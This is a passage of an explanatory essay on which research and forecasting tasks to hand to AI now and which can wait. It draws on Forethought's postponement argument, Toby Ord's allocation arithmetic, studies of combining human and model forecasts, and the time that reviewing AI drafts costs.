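Capacity is unlikely to grow that steadily, though. 80,000 Hours estimates that the AI-related part of this research has dozens of dedicated researchers. If it has 50, a 100-fold increase is equivalent to 5,000 researchers, and OpenAI has already run twice that many agents on a single math problem. Once an agent's work is as good as a researcher's, a company could provide the extra capacity within days. The date therefore depends much more on when agents' judgment becomes good enough than on how many agents there are, and judgment is the ability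 with the least data to extrapolate from.

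## What should be handed to AI now, and what should wait?

AI can already do much of the searching and calculating, and much of the forecasting of ordinary events, as long as someone checks the results that could change a decision. For now, people should choose the questions, set the values and judge the effects of untried projects. Some research can wait until AI is better at it. But even a question AI will probably answer later deserves some work today, because the answer may come too late.

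### Questions that can wait

Forethought's case for postponing research begins with a shortage of researchers, who have more open questions about AI strategy than time to study them. AI will eventually greatly increase the capacity for such research. Most extra work people do today could then be worth very little, unless it informs a decision before that point or makes the AI help arrive sooner. Forethought therefore wants researchers to ask which decisions people will face in the next few years and what they need to know to make them well.

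It applies this test to several fields, some of which concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

| Field | Worth studying now | Can probably wait |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents |
| AI safety | Dangers from AI that is not yet superintelligent | Detailed plans for how governments could control a superintelligence |
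| Concentration of power | Which checks and balances will stop working as AI spreads | Preventing coups that only very advanced AI would make possible |
| Space | Whether any big decisions could come early | How to divide up galaxies |
| Welfare of AI systems | Which early decisions will be hard to reverse | Exactly how companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves |

Forethought would also keep working on basic concepts, such as what kind of thing an AI system is. AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can come up with good new ones, so clearer concepts could improve later AI research. Even for questions that can wait, Forethought often recommends a quick first answer in case the timing is wrong.

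The same test works outside AI strategy. A funder who must spend the $10 million this year has to choose between Projects A and B now, but could postpone a study of what to support in 2035.

### How much work a postponed question still deserves

In the comments on Forethought's article, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that timing matters but argued that it should be only one of several factors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will do almost none. A month of research today keeps less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so on average it is worth about half as much as it would be if no AI help were expected. If the chance of AI help is 90%, it is worth about a tenth as much.

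Halving a project's value often doesn't change which project is best. Ord points out that a researcher's best project on one kind of question can easily be more than twice as valuable as their best project on another.

Ord also considered how a whole field should divide its effort if returns to research are logarithmic, which means that each extra month of work on a question is worth less in proportion to the work already done. If v is the importance of a question, x is the total months of work on it and p is the chance that AI will make today's work redundant, another month is worth roughly

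(1 − p) × v ÷ x

Researchers should aim to make this value the same for every question, since otherwise they could gain by moving a month from one question to another. For equally important questions, x should therefore be proportional to 1 − p. A question with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much work as one that can't wait, and a question with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much.

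Suppose a foundation has 15 months of research time for two new and equally important questions, and AI will not help with the first in time. If there is a 50% chance that AI will handle the second, the foundation should spend 10 months on the first and 5 on the second. If the chance is 90%, it should spend about 13.6 months on the first and 1.4 on the second.

These figures include work that other people have already done. If others had already spent 20 months on the urgent question and none on the one that could wait, then at 50% the foundation should give the urgent one only about 3 of its 15 months. So a neglected question may deserve more new work than a popular one, even when the popular one is more urgent.

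Ord acknowledges that AI might help only a moderate amount, which could change the result. For example, if AI only doubled the total work on a question, a month of research today would keep half its value.

### Planning for a future without AI help

A Forethought author accepted Ord's arithmetic but objected to simply discounting the value of current research by the chance of AI help. Research on a postponable question matters mostly if AI help doesn't arrive in time, so researchers should plan for that situation. Someone who studies space governance now, for instance, should assume that the eventual decision-makers won't have advanced AI to advise them.

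Research might have more or less influence in such a future. If a month of work would be three times as valuable there as the original estimate assumed, a 50% chance of AI help would leave it worth 1.5 times that estimate instead of half. If decision-makers there ignored the research, it would be worth almost nothing. The author was unsure which is more likely, and added that researchers may be able to raise the chance of timely AI help. Ord agreed that planning for a specific future is technically correct. He found it fairly easy to do within a project but harder when choosing between topics.

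They still disagreed about how confident anyone can be that AI help will come in time. The author thinks the chance is above 90% for some questions. By analogy, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would be much better at thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. Ord thinks few questions reach 90%, because outside researchers may not have access to the best AI, AI's engineering skill may improve rapidly well before its conceptual skill does, and ideas need time to spread. If officials will make a decision in five years and they need three years to accept a new idea, researchers have only two years to develop it.

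The evidence on current models supports Ord's second reason, since agents can do a week of programming but are still borderline at designing a useful new test. The disagreement matters most at high probabilities of AI help. Raising the probability from 90% to 95% halves a question's share of the work, while raising it from 50% to 55% reduces the share by a tenth.

Other readers gave more reasons to start early. One compared automating research to hiring, which is easier for people who know how to do the job themselves. A foundation whose staff have never compared two causes may not recognize a good comparison from an AI. Another pointed out that strategy is almost entirely thinking, while pandemic defenses also take time to build. If Project B takes four years to build, a perfect analysis three years from now could come too late.

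### What AI can take on today

*What would adults in the room know about AI risk* suggests two tests for handing a question to AI: whether AI can answer it well and safely, and whether people ought to answer it themselves. The author worries that people will hand over too much on some questions and too little on others.

Ordinary forecasts pass the first test. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system can give a similarly accurate forecast in minutes. AI can also find studies, build a spreadsheet of lives saved and suggest objections to a plan. But estimates of how much Project B would reduce pandemic risk have no comparable track record, so the funder should treat an AI's estimate as one opinion among several.

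The second test rules out handing over questions of value, such as how much a hen's suffering should count, because the funder is responsible for the answer.

Some researchers already divide their work similarly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) used AI to cover a large literature and draft text, while people provided direction, judgment and fact-checking. The researchers believe this made the report faster to write and more thorough, but they had no version written without AI for comparison.

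### When a worse forecaster improves a better one

A model's forecast can be useful to a funder even if it is no better than the forecast the funder already has. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) show this in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, using 4,974 past questions that each had an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of four language models had a Brier score about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. But combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones improved the score by 3.35% compared with the existing forecasts alone (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

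Suppose a market gives an event a 70% chance and a model gives it 55%. If events like this happen 67% of the time, the market is much closer than the model, but moving a fifth of the way from the market's forecast to the model's gives 67%. The model is useful because the market tends to be too high when the model gives a lower number. If the market's errors were unrelated to its disagreement with the model, there would be no reason to adjust the market's forecast toward the model's.

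The models helped most where few people had contributed to the existing forecast. In the markets and crowds with the fewest participants, the best combined forecast was about 20% of the way from the existing forecast to the models' forecast, compared with 3% in those with the most participants. On Polymarket, the gain from adding the models' forecasts was close to zero.

The benefit also roughly halved when the models saw the existing forecast first. This is compatible with earlier research cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), in which models became 17–28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast. A model that moves toward a good forecast becomes more accurate but has less to add to it. A funder who wants a second opinion should therefore ask for the model's estimate before revealing their own.

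Tiwari and colleagues tested open models without web search, so stronger systems might add more. In a separate test on 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar in size but could be due to chance. Their method relies entirely on the existing forecast until it has at least 150 past questions with known outcomes, and the funder has no comparable record for projects such as B.

### Different errors and known strengths

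Combining two forecasts helps when their errors differ and the better forecaster gets more weight. Suppose one forecaster is typically off by 10 percentage points and another by 20, and their errors are unrelated. A simple average is typically off by √(10² + 20²) ÷ 2, or about 11 points, which is worse than the better forecaster alone. Giving the better one 80% of the weight reduces the typical error to about 9 points. But if both always err in the same direction, even the weighted average is typically off by 12 points.

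Csaszar and colleagues found that the best model's ranking in the Kickstarter tournament became less accurate when combined with the best investor's. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) likewise argues that a group of models gains when its members are accurate and make different mistakes. Asking one model the same question many times is therefore a poor substitute for asking different models or people.

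People can also combine their knowledge with AI by betting in the same market. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) had people and simple trading programs bet on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. A funder relying on a few trials of Project A would want to know whether those results would hold up too. The mixed markets generally did as well as or better than the programs alone, except in marketing and education. There were only five studies in each of the six fields, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The programs were also much simpler than today's language models.

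### People who use AI to forecast

How people use AI may matter as much as whether they use it. In a pilot study, Ming (2026) asked 77 adults, some with access to AI, to forecast live Polymarket questions. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* reports their Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 25.

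| Forecasters | Score |
|---|---|
| 35 people without AI | 14.7 |
| 24 people who mostly copied the AI | 10.4 |
| 9 people who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 31.7 |
| 9 people who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 3.8 |
| Four AI models alone, on average | 5.5 |
| The market price | 3.5 |

The people who used AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. According to Ming, they used the model to reinforce their opinions rather than challenge them. The people who reasoned back and forth with AI did slightly better than the best models alone, which scored 4.6, but no better than the market.

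The two most interesting groups had only nine people each. Ming also grouped people afterwards by how they had worked, so the study can't show that a funder would forecast better by changing their approach. Those who reasoned back and forth were more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong, which may have helped them in other ways. The survey of forecasting agents describes a more reassuring preregistered study, in which AI help made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers told the assistant to be overconfident.

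### When checking uses up the time saved

An AI draft saves time only if checking and fixing it takes less time than doing the work by hand. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works through an example from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. An expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task. GPT-5 writes a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and the expert takes 109 minutes to review it. If 39% of the drafts are good enough and the expert redoes the rest from scratch, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI, even though GPT-5 writes its draft about 90 times as fast as the expert does the task.

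If only 28% of the drafts are good enough, checking the drafts and redoing the bad ones uses up all the time saved. At 20%, the expert would be about half an hour faster without AI.

Newer models write better drafts than GPT-5, and experts can often fix a draft without starting over. But an expert who still spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft can work at most about 3.7 times as fast as without AI, however good the model is. Strategic research may take even longer to check. If verifying a memo on Project B takes half as long as writing one, AI saves time only if more than half of its memos are good enough.

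People may not notice when AI slows them down. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. A follow-up became unreliable because programmers refused to work without AI. Tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial shows why a foundation should time its staff instead of asking them how much time they saved.

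Using AI can also create work for colleagues. In a survey of engineers in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of those who answered said they had to deal with colleagues' work that they suspected came from AI, and the average time lost was 1.6 hours a week. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that faster drafts can slow down a whole organization if errors slip through review and create more work later.

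Checking AI's work less is the easiest way to save time, but it is risky for anyone who trusts AI too much. Lijo had one AI model check another's short reports on company finances, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The checker caught every mistake when given the true error rate, but when Lijo gave it an error rate of only 3%, it checked far fewer figures and let a mistake through in 22.5% of the reports. The experiment did not involve people, but a funder impressed by a model's benchmark scores could also check too little.

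A user needs a long record of success on the same kind of task before they can stop checking the AI's work altogether. About 300 drafts in a row without an error would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of drafts contain one. A foundation could build such a record for copying figures from published trials, but not for estimating Project B's effect.

Making drafts easier to check is often more useful than making them slightly better. The funder could ask for the exact passage that supports each figure, then spend most of the checking time on the few figures that could change the decision, such as the chance of a pandemic.

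### What people lose by handing work over

Some work is valuable partly because of what people learn by doing it. Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that people who leave a forecast to AI miss the chance to think the problem through, much like students who have AI write their essays. Harford cites research showing that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization.

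A reader with experience in scenario planning made a similar point about Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, which proposes tools that would produce scenarios on demand. The reader thinks the main benefit of scenario planning often comes from getting the right people to think about the future together. If AI did that thinking for them, decision-makers could lose the skill. They might also consider too few options, because people with inside knowledge would no longer be involved.

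The funder's staff could keep much of this benefit by spending an afternoon writing their own estimates and list of options before they consult AI. They would also avoid influencing the model's answer, which would make it more useful as a second opinion.
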